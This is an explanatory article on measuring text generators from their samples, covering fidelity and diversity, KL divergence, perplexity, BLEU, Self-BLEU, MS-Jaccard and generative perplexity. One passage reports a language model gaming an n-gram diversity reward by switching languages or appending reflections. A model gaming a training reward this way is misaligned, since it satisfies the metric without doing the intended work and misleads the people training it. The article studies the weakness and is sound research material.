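# Measuring text generators from their samples: fidelity, diversity and Fréchet distances

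## What it means to judge a text generator from its samples

A text generator is a computer model that produces a new piece of text each time someone runs it. Large language models are the most familiar kind. To find out how well a generator imitates human writing, researchers can draw a few thousand texts from it and measure how far that collection is from a few thousand texts written by people. Since the late 2010s they have proposed many such measures. Some count shared phrases, and others turn each text into a point in space and compare the two sets of points. None has become the accepted standard for judging quality and variety together.

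Mathematically, a text generator is a probability distribution P over strings of words, the definition used in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022). P(x) is the probability that the next text generated is x. This distribution depends on the whole procedure that produces text, not only on the trained network. For instance, a common setting called nucleus sampling drops the least likely words at every step, so a text has probability zero if any of its words would be dropped at that position. A network with nucleus sampling is therefore a different generator from the same network without it.

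Human text is a second distribution, Q, which nobody can write down. Evaluators instead treat a reference corpus as independent draws from Q. Pimentel and colleagues put the usual size of an evaluation set at one to ten thousand sentences.

### How generators are made, and how they go wrong

Most generators are maximum-likelihood language models. Such a model breaks the probability of a text into a chain of next-word predictions:

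P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the network to give the texts in the training data the highest probability it can. To generate text, the model picks a first word at random according to its predictions, adds it to the text, predicts the next word, and repeats until the text ends.

Temperature controls how random that choice is. The program divides the model's raw scores for the candidate words by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the likeliest words and a high one makes the probabilities more even. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) shows samples from one news model at four temperatures. At 2.0 the sentences were ungrammatical. At 1.0 they were grammatical but wandered, and at 0.7 they were sound and still varied. At 0 the model produced the same sentence about a company's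 share price every time.

A text GAN (generative adversarial network) trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real texts from generated ones, and rewards the generator for texts that the discriminator classifies as real. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator stops producing whole kinds of text that occur in its training data. Caccia and colleagues found that most of the official text GAN implementations were prone to an extreme form of it. Nearly all the early text GAN papers reported the quality of the sentences but didn't measure the loss of variety, which is a large part of why researchers looked for better measures.

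### Fidelity and diversity

Judging a text generator from its samples involves two properties, fidelity and diversity. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) define fidelity as how similar the evaluated text is to the reference text, and diversity as how broadly that text covers the kinds of text in the reference distribution. Other papers call fidelity "quality" or "precision", and call diversity "variance", "variety", "recall" or "coverage".

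Diversity in this sense is relative to a corpus, and it differs from plain variety. A model that picks every word with equal probability is as varied as possible, as *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) points out, but it writes gibberish.

An invented example shows how fidelity differs from diversity. Suppose human text is half news and half fiction. Generator A writes flawless news but no fiction. Generator B writes news and fiction in the right proportions but garbles both. A good pair of scores would give A a nearly perfect score for fidelity and about half the maximum for diversity, and would give B a low fidelity score and a high diversity score. A good single score should rank both below a generator that writes clean news and clean fiction, but it cannot show a developer which fault to fix. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of FID, the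 standard measure for image generators.

Human readers will see what is wrong with B at once but will probably miss what is wrong with A, because raters usually look at one sample at a time. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) observes that this setup can measure only precision, so a model that produces a few very good sentences does well. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) notes that a model that copies its training data also does well.

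In translation, the evaluator has a source sentence and one or a few acceptable answers, and can compare each output with its own reference. BLEU, a word-overlap score, comes from that setting. Giving the same good translation every time for the same source is not a defect. Open-ended generation has no correct output to match, so the reference set is every sentence people might write. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) argue in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* that closeness to some member of this set shows that a sentence is valid, but not how much of the set the generator covers.

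### KL divergence in two directions

The faults of A and B correspond to the two directions of one quantity, KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It measures how badly one distribution stands in for another, and it is not symmetric. In the first direction,

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log [ Q(x) / P(x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Each text counts in proportion to how often people write it, so the total is large when the generator gives little probability to something people do write. This direction punishes missing kinds of text. Swapping the roles gives

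KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

and now each text counts in proportion to how often the generator writes it. The total is large when the generator produces things people would not write, so this direction punishes implausible text. Both are zero when P and Q agree exactly, and only then. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, treat the two as a pair of error types, false negatives for the first direction and false positives for the second.

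The invented generator A gives every news text twice its human probability, so KL(P ‖ Q) is only log 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It gives every story probability zero, so KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite. For B, suppose that one text in a hundred is clean and the other ninety-nine are strings no human would write. Then KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite and KL(Q ‖ P) is log 100, about 4.6 nats.

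A small change in a generator can make these infinite values finite. If A produced one ordinary story in every hundred texts, its KL(Q ‖ P) would drop from infinity to about 1.6, which is better than B's. Someone reading a few dozen samples could easily miss the change.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters in training. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, considers a model too simple to fit data that comes in several clumps. Minimising KL(Q ‖ P), as maximum-likelihood training does, tends to make such a model more like generator B, spreading over all the clumps and putting probability in the empty gaps between them. Minimising KL(P ‖ Q) tends to make it more like generator A, concentrating on the largest clump and missing the others.

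### Why held-out likelihood does not settle the matter

For a maximum-likelihood language model there is an obvious test, and the field has long relied on it. Keep some real texts out of training and compute how probable the model makes them. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, where lower is better. The link to KL divergence is exact:

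average of −log P(x) over human text = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

H(Q), the entropy of human text, is the same for every model tested on the same data, so ranking models by held-out likelihood is the same as ranking them by KL(Q ‖ P). This ranking needs only each model's probabilities for real texts. Ranking by KL(P ‖ Q) would need the probability under Q of texts the model generated, which a corpus does not provide.

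Many generators provide no usable probability for a text. GAN training does not require an explicit probability model. Autoencoder-based generators turn a random code into a sentence, and the probability of that sentence is an average over every code that could have produced it, which Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018), in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, describe as intractable. The pressing case today is the diffusion language model, which starts from noise or blanked-out text and revises many positions at once over repeated passes. Computing the probability of a finished text would require summing over all the routes from noise to that text, and Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, note that the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the text and the number of passes.

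Developers of diffusion models often report a lower bound on the likelihood instead. The gap between this bound and the true likelihood depends on the model's hidden structure. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Generative Frontiers* that the gap is generally intractable too, so bounds from differently built models can't be compared. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) report in *SOL* that the bound is tight for models that blank words out and looser for models that replace them with random ones. A better number may therefore reflect only a tighter bound. Many recent models have no known bound.

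Perplexity can also mislead when a model assigns zero probability to a test sentence. Hashimoto and colleagues imagine a model that is perfect except that it cannot produce one test sentence, which makes its perplexity infinite. Nucleus sampling routinely creates such zeros, even while it improves the text.

When a GAN does assign probabilities to text, its perplexity can be much higher than that of a model trained by maximum likelihood. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, report a perplexity of 154 on news text for their GAN and 42 for a maximum-likelihood model, although they found the two comparable on measures of quality and diversity. Semeniuta and colleagues consider perplexity unfair to GANs, which are not trained to minimize it. That is a reasonable objection to the comparison, but perplexity is still meaningful, since one would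 also expect a high value from a generator that had dropped part of the language.

The other problem affects even models with exact probabilities. The test scores each word given the real words before it, but when a model generates text, it continues its own words. If those words form a sentence unlike anything in its training data, its next prediction may be poor. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and they disagree about how much damage it does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that errors accumulate as a model generates and that perplexity fails to capture this. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues had models continue real openings instead of their own. The continuations improved, but only to a limited extent, and the damage did not seem to grow as the text got longer.

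*Generalization in Generation* (2019) observes that scoring a model on real prefixes follows from the chain rule, so it is not a mistake, and anyone who cares only about likelihood has nothing to fix. The dispute is about how bad the text gets when the model continues from its own output. Whatever the answer, held-out likelihood is calculated without any generated text, so it is at best weak evidence about what the model writes on its own.

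Log-likelihood is only weakly tied to sample quality, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. Suppose an excellent model is mixed with a terrible one, so that the output comes from the terrible one 99 times in 100. The mixture still gives every real item at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gave it, so the log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats per item, however large the item is. Theis and colleagues had images in mind, for which the likelihoods of rival models can differ by thousands of nats. For text, the effect on perplexity depends on length. A loss of 4.6 nats raises perplexity by less than half a percent over a thousand-word article, which is easy to overlook, but by about a quarter over a twenty-word sentence. Generator B, as specified above, is such a mixture.

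The reverse case is a lookup table of training examples. It produces convincing samples and has poor likelihood on anything new.

### Working from samples alone

Hashimoto and colleagues describe an ideal test that would detect both faults. The best possible classifier sorts an equal mix of human and generated texts. The score is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they never overlap. For generator A, the best classifier labels every story human and all news machine-generated. It is wrong only on the human-written news, which is a quarter of the mix, so A scores 0.5. For generator B, it is wrong only on the rare clean outputs, and B scores 0.01.

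This test therefore ranks A far above B. Held-out likelihood is infinitely bad for A, so it ranks B higher. Which generator is closer to human text depends on the distance chosen. The ideal classifier is also unavailable in practice, because it requires knowing both P and Q. A human judge does not know which texts a generator never writes, and Hashimoto and colleagues consider trained classifiers too unreliable for rigorous evaluation.

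The remaining option is to compare two sets of text, which is possible for a generator of any design. Kornhardt and colleagues want such a measure to need only samples, be zero exactly when the distributions agree, reflect both quality and coverage, give stable values as the number of samples changes, and take little compute.

Two piles of long texts will hardly ever have a text in common, so exact matching cannot compare them. The measures instead replace each text with a coarser representation that can recur across the piles or at least lie close to others. One choice is n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, such as the 4-gram "the end of the". Another is an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network computes for a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. The choice affects what counts as covering a kind of text. For example, generator B's garbled stories may share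 few long n-grams with real fiction but still have embeddings close to it. Fiction would then appear largely missing from B's output when measured with n-grams but present when measured with embeddings.

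## Word-overlap scores: BLEU, Self-BLEU and MS-Jaccard

The first sample-based scores for text GANs counted n-grams. They descend from BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues published in 2002 for grading machine translation. BLEU takes a candidate sentence and one or more reference translations, and computes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Call this share p₁ for single words, p₂ for pairs of adjacent words, and so on. The score is the geometric mean of these shares, multiplied by a penalty for short sentences:

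BLEU-N = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference closest to it in length, and less than 1 otherwise. Without it, a candidate consisting of one common word could get a perfect score. BLEU also limits credit for repetition, so a word that occurs twice in the candidate counts twice only if at least one reference contains it twice. If any of the shares is zero, the score is zero, although many programs add a small correction to avoid this.

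### BLEU against a whole corpus

Because freely written sentences have no references of their own, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, which introduced an early text GAN, used the entire test set as the references for every generated sentence. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) writes the resulting score as an average over the generated set:

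corpus-BLEU(S_gen, S_ref) = (1 / |S_gen|) · Σ BLEU(s, S_ref)

where s runs over the generated sentences. A sentence now scores well if its phrases occur anywhere among thousands of human sentences, even if no two of the phrases come from the same one.

An invented reference corpus has three sentences: "a man rides a horse", "a dog sleeps on the sofa" and "the horse eats grass". A generator writes "a dog rides a horse". All five words occur in the corpus, and so do three of the four word pairs (only "dog rides" is new), so BLEU-2 is √(1 × 3/4), or about 0.87. The generator also writes "a man sleeps on the sofa" and "a dog eats the sofa", which score 0.89 and 0.71. The mean of the three scores is 0.82. "A dog rides a horse" scores higher than the more believable "a dog eats the sofa" because BLEU-2 checks only single words and adjacent pairs.

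Yu and colleagues scored Chinese quatrains with BLEU-2, because most words in classical Chinese poems have one or two characters. SeqGAN's poems scored 0.739, against 0.667 for a maximum-likelihood model and 0.746 for real poems. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry then judged whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems, and their judgments ranked the three sources in the same order. This is some support for BLEU as a rough measure of fidelity, but not as a measure of diversity, since the poems were assessed one at a time in both tests.

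### Self-BLEU

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a software platform for comparing text generators, knew of no good measure of diversity and proposed one based on BLEU. Self-BLEU scores each generated sentence with all the other generated sentences as its references, and averages the results:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1 / |S|) · Σ BLEU(s, S without s)

A high Self-BLEU means the sentences resemble one another, so lower values indicate more diversity. In the invented example, the references for "a dog rides a horse" are now the generator's other two sentences. The word "a" occurs twice in the sentence but only once in each reference, so it counts once. "Dog" also matches, which makes two words out of five. Of the four pairs of adjacent words, only "a dog" appears in the references. The sentence's score is √(2/5 × 1/4), or about 0.32.

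| Generated sentence | BLEU-2 against the human sentences | BLEU-2 against the other generated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| a man sleeps on the sofa | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| a dog rides a horse | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| a dog eats the sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.82 (corpus BLEU-2) | 0.42 (Self-BLEU-2) |

The three human sentences have no word pair in common, so their Self-BLEU-2 is 0, and the generated set is less varied by this measure. The human score is the sensible target, and a generator that scores far below it probably makes mistakes that people don't.

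Zhu and colleagues compared several generators on COCO, a collection of image captions. LeakGAN, a text GAN whose discriminator passes information to the generator, had the highest BLEU-5 on test captions, at 0.230 against 0.189 for a maximum-likelihood model. But it also had the highest Self-BLEU-5, at 0.780 against 0.408, which Zhu and colleagues interpreted as a sign of serious mode collapse.

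Distinct-n measures variety with less computation. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines it as the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of words. The three generated sentences contain 11 different word pairs and 16 words, so their distinct-2 is 0.69.

### One name for several calculations

Some published Self-BLEU scores do not follow the formula above. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that Texygen's code stores one batch of samples as the references and scores later batches against it, so the score compares two separate sets of samples. When the code was changed to use the same set as both the scored samples and the references, every model scored exactly 1. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports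 that the original code includes each sentence among its own references, which probably explains this result, because each sentence then matches itself perfectly.

Comparing two sets is a reasonable definition if both come from the same generator. Each sentence is then compared with references drawn independently from that generator, as in the original definition, and the expected score is the same if the number of references is the same. But the score can be misleading if the stored batch comes from an earlier stage of training. A generator that has since collapsed onto a few new sentences may share few phrases with its old samples, and it will then score like a diverse generator.

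*Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* uses a pairwise version of Self-BLEU, which averages BLEU over all pairs of sentences. Each sentence is compared with only one reference at a time, so fewer of its n-grams match. For the three sentences above, the pairwise score is 0.21, half the usual Self-BLEU.

The number of samples matters for the same reason. With more references, a sentence has more chances of a match, so Self-BLEU rises even though the generator is the same. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) scores each of 1,000 sentences against the other 999, and notes that the Texygen paper does not make clear how many it used. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* compares only five outputs at a time, all written for the same input. Scoring time also grows with the square of the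 number of texts, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out, so ten times as many samples take about a hundred times as long.

Such differences can be large. For LeakGAN on COCO captions, Caccia and colleagues report a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.51, while the Texygen paper reports 0.78. Self-BLEU scores are therefore safe to compare only within one paper, when the same code computed them on sets of the same size.

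### How bad text gets good scores

The simplest way to get a perfect BLEU score is to repeat one sentence from the reference corpus. Every n-gram then has a match, and the rest of the corpus doesn't affect the score. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* points out this flaw and the opposite one, that a good sentence scores lower if it contains a phrase that isn't in the corpus.

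Self-BLEU has the reverse weakness, since nonsense can get a perfect score. If a generator writes "grass on horse a", "sofa rides the man" and "eats sleeps dog the", no word pair occurs twice, so Self-BLEU-2 is 0, the best possible value. Distinct-n is also high for random words.

Each score exposes the other's simplest failure: the repeated sentence has the worst possible Self-BLEU, and the random words have a BLEU-2 of 0. Researchers accordingly took to reporting both. But a generator can match human text on both and still write badly, as de Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed with a 5-gram model. This is an old kind of language model that looks only at the previous four words and chooses the next one according to how often each continuation occurred in the training data. Theirs used Kneser-Ney smoothing, a standard way of falling back on shorter contexts when the longer one is rare.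 They trained it on news sentences and obtained these scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 20.67 | 19.73 |
| Training data | 20.73 | 20.73 |

The model scores almost as well as real news on BLEU and is slightly more varied according to Self-BLEU, yet de Masson d'Autume and colleagues describe its samples as very poor. This happens because the model makes each run of five words plausible without using any earlier words, and BLEU-5 only checks runs of up to five words.

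An even cruder generator would score just as well. Suppose its only readable output is one sentence copied from the reference corpus, which it prints 21% of the time, and the rest is random words. The copied sentence scores 100 on both measures and the random strings score about 0, so both averages are about 21, almost the same as for real news.

Caccia and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a news model trained by maximum likelihood until its BLEU equalled that of the training data, then read some samples. The sentences were sometimes grammatical, but each made little sense as a whole; one mentioned a "secret free environment based on competition". To get good samples consistently, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice that of the training data.

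Real news may score low on BLEU because it is full of names, figures and turns of phrase that occur nowhere else in the corpus. A model's text can contain just as many unmatched phrases because of mistakes, and BLEU doesn't distinguish mistakes from new phrases, so matching the human score doesn't guarantee human quality. Caccia and colleagues examined only a handful of sentences, but Semeniuta and colleagues also found, using deliberately damaged text, that neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU detects a loss of meaning.

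### Comparing n-gram frequencies in both directions

Self-BLEU doesn't use human text, so it can measure variety but not coverage. One way to measure coverage is backward BLEU, which scores each human sentence with the generated set as its references. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* uses it in place of Self-BLEU. If the generator only repeats "a dog sleeps on the sofa", one of the three human sentences in the example scores 1 and the other two score 0, so backward BLEU-2 is 0.33 while ordinary BLEU-2 is 1.

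Montahaei and colleagues combine the two directions in a single score, MS-Jaccard. The name comes from the Jaccard index, which divides the size of the overlap between two sets by the size of their union. "MS" stands for multi-set, a set that keeps count of repetitions. For each length n, with S₁ the generated sentences and S₂ the human ones,

score_n = Σ min{C_n(g, S₁), C_n(g, S₂)} / Σ max{C_n(g, S₁), C_n(g, S₂)}

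The sums run over every n-gram g that occurs in either set. C_n(g, S) is the number of times g occurs in S divided by the number of sentences in S, so sets of different sizes are comparable. MS-Jaccard-N is the geometric mean of score₁ to score_N. It is 1 when all the frequencies match in the two sets, and higher is better.

In the example, the generated sentences contain 13 word pairs and the human ones 12, counting repetitions, and they have 7 in common. The larger of the two counts for each pair add up to 18, so score₂ is 7/18. For single words the ratio is 13/18, which makes MS-Jaccard-2 about 0.53.

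| Output | BLEU-2 | Self-BLEU-2 | MS-Jaccard-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three generated sentences | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| "a dog sleeps on the sofa", three times | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| The three strings of random words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The three human sentences themselves | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An n-gram that appears in only the human text or only the generated text adds to the denominator but not the numerator, so the score falls both when the generator misses kinds of text that people write and when it produces garbled text. Overusing an n-gram also lowers the score. The repeated sentence contains "the sofa" three times and the human corpus contains it once, so the two extra copies add only to the denominator.

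A larger example is the invented generator A from earlier, which writes flawless news but none of the fiction that makes up half of human text. If news and fiction shared no n-grams and their sentences were equally long, A would produce every news n-gram at twice the human rate, and its MS-Jaccard would be 1/3. Its BLEU would be about as high as that of real news.

On real data the new score can reverse a ranking. Montahaei and colleagues compared a maximum-likelihood model with RankGAN, a text GAN whose discriminator ranks sentences by how realistic they are. These are their results on COCO captions, with the training captions scored as if a generator had produced them:

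| | Training captions | Maximum-likelihood model | RankGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.926 | 0.891 | 0.927 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.794 | 0.715 | 0.782 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.622 | 0.507 | 0.569 |
| BLEU-5 | 0.454 | 0.334 | 0.376 |
| MS-Jaccard-2 | 0.760 | 0.655 | 0.440 |
| MS-Jaccard-3 | 0.585 | 0.473 | 0.323 |
| MS-Jaccard-4 | 0.430 | 0.322 | 0.224 |
| MS-Jaccard-5 | 0.306 | 0.210 | 0.147 |

RankGAN wins on BLEU but loses on MS-Jaccard at every n-gram length. Its Self-BLEU-5 of 0.402, against 0.268 for the maximum-likelihood model and 0.329 for the training captions, suggests that it repeats itself. On news text, SeqGAN also beats RankGAN on BLEU-2 to BLEU-5 but has a lower MS-Jaccard at each length.

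RankGAN's lead on BLEU is somewhat doubtful. Montahaei and colleagues stopped training the GANs at their best validation BLEU-4 but stopped the maximum-likelihood model according to held-out likelihood, which favours the GANs on BLEU. In the Texygen paper, the maximum-likelihood model scored higher than RankGAN on BLEU-3 to BLEU-5 when the references were COCO test captions. RankGAN scored higher at every n-gram length only when the references were the training captions, as one would expect of a model that reuses phrases it has seen. The MS-Jaccard gap is probably too wide for the stopping rule to explain.

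Even the training captions score only 0.306 on MS-Jaccard-5, because two samples of human writing have few long n-grams in common. A generator's score therefore needs to be compared with a human score computed on sets of the same size. Like any single score, MS-Jaccard doesn't show which fault a generator has. It also pools the n-grams of all sentences, so it discards which phrases occurred in the same sentence. The 5-gram model would presumably do well on it, because such a model reproduces the frequencies of short word sequences.

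### N-gram diversity as a training reward

Developers now also use diversity scores to train language models, because training for quality alone tends to make a model's answers alike. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight answers to each prompt and rewarded each answer with its quality score multiplied by a diversity score. In their main method, Darling, a trained classifier decided which answers meant the same thing. For comparison, they replaced the classifier with the share of an answer's 4-grams that appeared in none of the other seven answers.

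On competition mathematics, the model raised its 4-gram score without producing new solutions by switching to another language or adding reflections on the problem's difficulty. In one example, after giving its final answer, it discussed which parts had been tough, what it had learned and how hard it would rate the question. Such passages contain many 4-grams that appear in no other answer.

| Reward for a 4-billion-parameter model | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved within 128 attempts |
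|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × 4-gram diversity | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × classifier diversity | 26.9% | 61.0% |

These are averages over four sets of problems. The 4-gram reward made little difference in either column, so it did little damage but provided almost none of the benefit of rewarding diversity.

The 4-gram reward did better on general instructions and creative writing. A judging model scored its answers about as high as Darling's. NoveltyBench counts how many of a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. Training with the 4-gram reward gave an average of 3.59 different answers, compared with 5.49 for Darling and 2.08 for training on quality alone. This comparison somewhat favours Darling, because Li and colleagues trained Darling's classifier on the same human judgements that underlie the benchmark's classifier.

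Training on quality alone cut the number of different answers from 5.28 to 2.08, but distinct-4 fell only from 93.9% to 92.8% because the model was giving the same few answers in different words.

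## Scoring samples with a second language model, in both directions

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so evaluators can use one to score another generator's samples. Semeniuta and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. The language-model score is the negative average log-probability of the samples under a model trained on real text. For the reverse language-model score, the evaluator trains a new model on the samples and measures how well it predicts held-out human text.

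With R_Q for a scorer trained on human text and R_P for a scorer trained on samples from the generator P, the definitions are

language-model score = average of −log R_Q(x) over generated texts = H(P) + KL(P ‖ R_Q)

reverse score = average of −log R_P(x) over human texts = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R_P)

Many papers report either score as a perplexity. Lower values count as better.

With perfect scorers, R_Q would equal Q and R_P would equal P, so each score would contain one direction of the KL divergence. The language-model score would contain KL(P ‖ Q), which penalizes implausible text, so it measures fidelity. The reverse score would contain KL(Q ‖ P), which mainly penalizes missing kinds of text. The reverse score also rises when samples are garbled, because a model trained on garbled sentences predicts good ones less well. In effect, it estimates held-out likelihood for generators that provide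 no probabilities.

The entropy terms make the two scores behave differently. H(Q) is the same for every generator, but H(P) is the generator's own entropy, so a generator can improve its language-model score just by becoming less varied. The invented generator A writes flawless news and no fiction. If news and fiction are equally predictable, A gets exactly the same language-model score as human text. If news is more predictable, A scores better than human text. Its reverse score would be poor, since a model trained only on news predicts fiction badly.

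### Results, and a clash of names

*Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017) applied both scores to text, using 100,000 samples from each generator for the reverse score. A scorer trained on real sentences had a perplexity of 27.4 on held-out real sentences and 18.8 on samples from an ordinary language model. But a scorer trained on those samples had a perplexity of 90.6 on real text. The new autoencoder scored worse than the language model in the forward direction, at 44.3, but better in reverse, at 82.2. An older type of autoencoder that had collapsed had a reverse score of 980.

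That paper used "reverse" in the same sense as Semeniuta and colleagues. Cífka and colleagues use it for the opposite direction, so their "forward cross entropy" is the reverse score and their "reverse cross entropy" is the language-model score. They trained several generators on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries and asked human raters to judge the fluency of the samples from 1 to 5. The table gives their results, using Semeniuta and colleagues' names for the two scores, which are average negative log-probabilities.

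| Source of the sentences | Reverse score | Language-model score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training sentences | 73.11 | 75.38 | 4.42 |
| Ordinary language model | 78.50 | 88.75 | 2.69 |
| Variational autoencoder | 79.75 | 65.46 | 3.46 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 74.01 | 82.34 | 2.61 |

The variational autoencoder's language-model score is well below that of real sentences. This is a warning sign, because a generator that matched human text exactly would get the same score as human text from any scorer. A lower score means the generator concentrates on sentences the scorer predicts easily, and Cífka and colleagues regard it as a clear sign of mode collapse.

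KL divergence is never negative, so the autoencoder's entropy is at most 65.46. The entropy of human text is 75.38 minus the scorer's divergence from human text. The autoencoder is therefore less varied than human text unless that divergence is 9.92 or more per sentence. This is possible, since Cífka and colleagues trained the scorer on a different news corpus. However, the reverse score also suggests a loss of variety, at 79.75 against 73.11 for real sentences. Another version of the same autoencoder showed a more extreme pattern, with a language-model score of 59.59 and a reverse score of 112.16.

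Given a random code, the autoencoders chose the most likely word at every step. This makes the wording more predictable on any topic, so low entropy need not mean that whole topics are missing. The ordinary language model presumably drew its words at random, so part of its disadvantage on the language-model score may come from the sampling method.

The adversarial autoencoder shows the opposite pattern. Its reverse score is almost as good as that of real sentences, yet raters gave its samples only 2.61 for fluency. This fits the weakness described earlier, that KL(Q ‖ P) penalizes a generator only slightly for bad text as long as it also covers the good text. The reverse score therefore reflects both diversity and fidelity, but gives fidelity less weight.

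Together, the two scores can reveal a tradeoff between precision and recall. Semeniuta and colleagues compared a language model with a version of SeqGAN. The GAN was slightly better on the language-model score (27.1 against 28.7) but clearly worse on the reverse score (94.6 against 80.3). They interpret this as a gain in precision with a large loss of recall.

### Costs and biases

The reverse score requires training a new scorer for every generator. Semeniuta and colleagues tried up to 100 settings for each model and found that this took too much computation, so they used a Fréchet distance between sentence embeddings instead. They also note that the reverse score can be biased if the scorer is too weak to learn the distribution or the samples are too few to represent it. Reverse scores are therefore comparable only when the scorer and the number of samples are the same. Neither direction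 detects copying, since a generator that memorised its training texts and drew from them at random would score like real text on both.

The language-model score needs only one scorer for all generators, but the choice can change the ranking. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and had them continue Wikipedia passages. They then scored the continuations with the original GPT-2 models and with OPT-2.7B, a larger model from another family. These are the perplexities:

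| Generator | Scored by GPT-2 small | Scored by GPT-2 medium | Scored by GPT-2 large | Scored by OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21.08 | 23.20 | 22.87 | 24.24 |
| Medium | 24.35 | 17.48 | 18.56 | 19.08 |
| Large | 24.36 | 19.06 | 15.04 | 17.20 |

Each GPT-2 scorer gives its best score to the generator built from it. OPT also ranks the large generator first, but the small GPT-2 scorer ranks the small generator first, although one would expect that generator to write the worst text. The reverse score may have a similar bias, because a scorer presumably learns most easily from a generator with a similar design.

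### Generative perplexity

The language-model score has become a standard measure for diffusion language models, whose exact likelihoods are generally intractable. Their developers call it generative perplexity and usually compute it with GPT-2-large. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) gives the formula

generative perplexity = exp[ −(1 / (N · n)) · Σ log R(x_j | x₁ … x_j₋₁) ]

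where R is the scorer and the sum runs over all n tokens (words or pieces of words) of all N samples. Pynadath and colleagues explain the choice of scorer. Small diffusion models usually train on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, so GPT-2 is a reasonable stand-in for the distribution of that text.

As with Self-BLEU, papers use one name for several calculations. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) averages the perplexities of the individual samples. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) does the same, but ignores everything from the first end-of-text marker onwards. For two equally long samples with perplexities of 10 and 90, averaging gives 50, while the formula above gives 30.

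Repetitive text lowers generative perplexity because the scorer predicts each token from the preceding ones. Once a phrase has occurred a few times, the scorer gives a high probability to its occurring again, so every further copy adds easy tokens to the average. He and colleagues took Wikipedia paragraphs of about 250 tokens and appended copies of the last four tokens:

| Copies appended | GPT-2 perplexity |
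|---|---|
| 0 | 21.81 |
| 10 | 15.48 |
| 20 | 10.70 |
| 30 | 8.08 |

Thirty copies add 120 tokens. If the scorer had predicted all of them with certainty, the perplexity would have been about 8, so the repetition added almost nothing to the total negative log-likelihood. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) also found that perplexity fell as repeated tokens were added, and noted that longer texts tend to have lower perplexity anyway.

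Text that doesn't loop can also get a misleadingly low perplexity. He et al. joined random picks from the ten most frequent 4-grams in Wikipedia. The meaningless result had a perplexity of 4.46, compared with 25.64 for real paragraphs.

To catch repetition, developers report the unigram entropy of the samples beside generative perplexity:

H(x) = −Σ f_v log f_v

Here f_v is the fraction of tokens in sample x that are v. The entropy is zero if a sample repeats a single token, and it rises as the sample uses more distinct tokens and uses them more evenly. Developers average the entropy over the samples. Pynadath and colleagues found a mean of 5.43 nats on OpenWebText, with most texts between 5.2 and 5.7.

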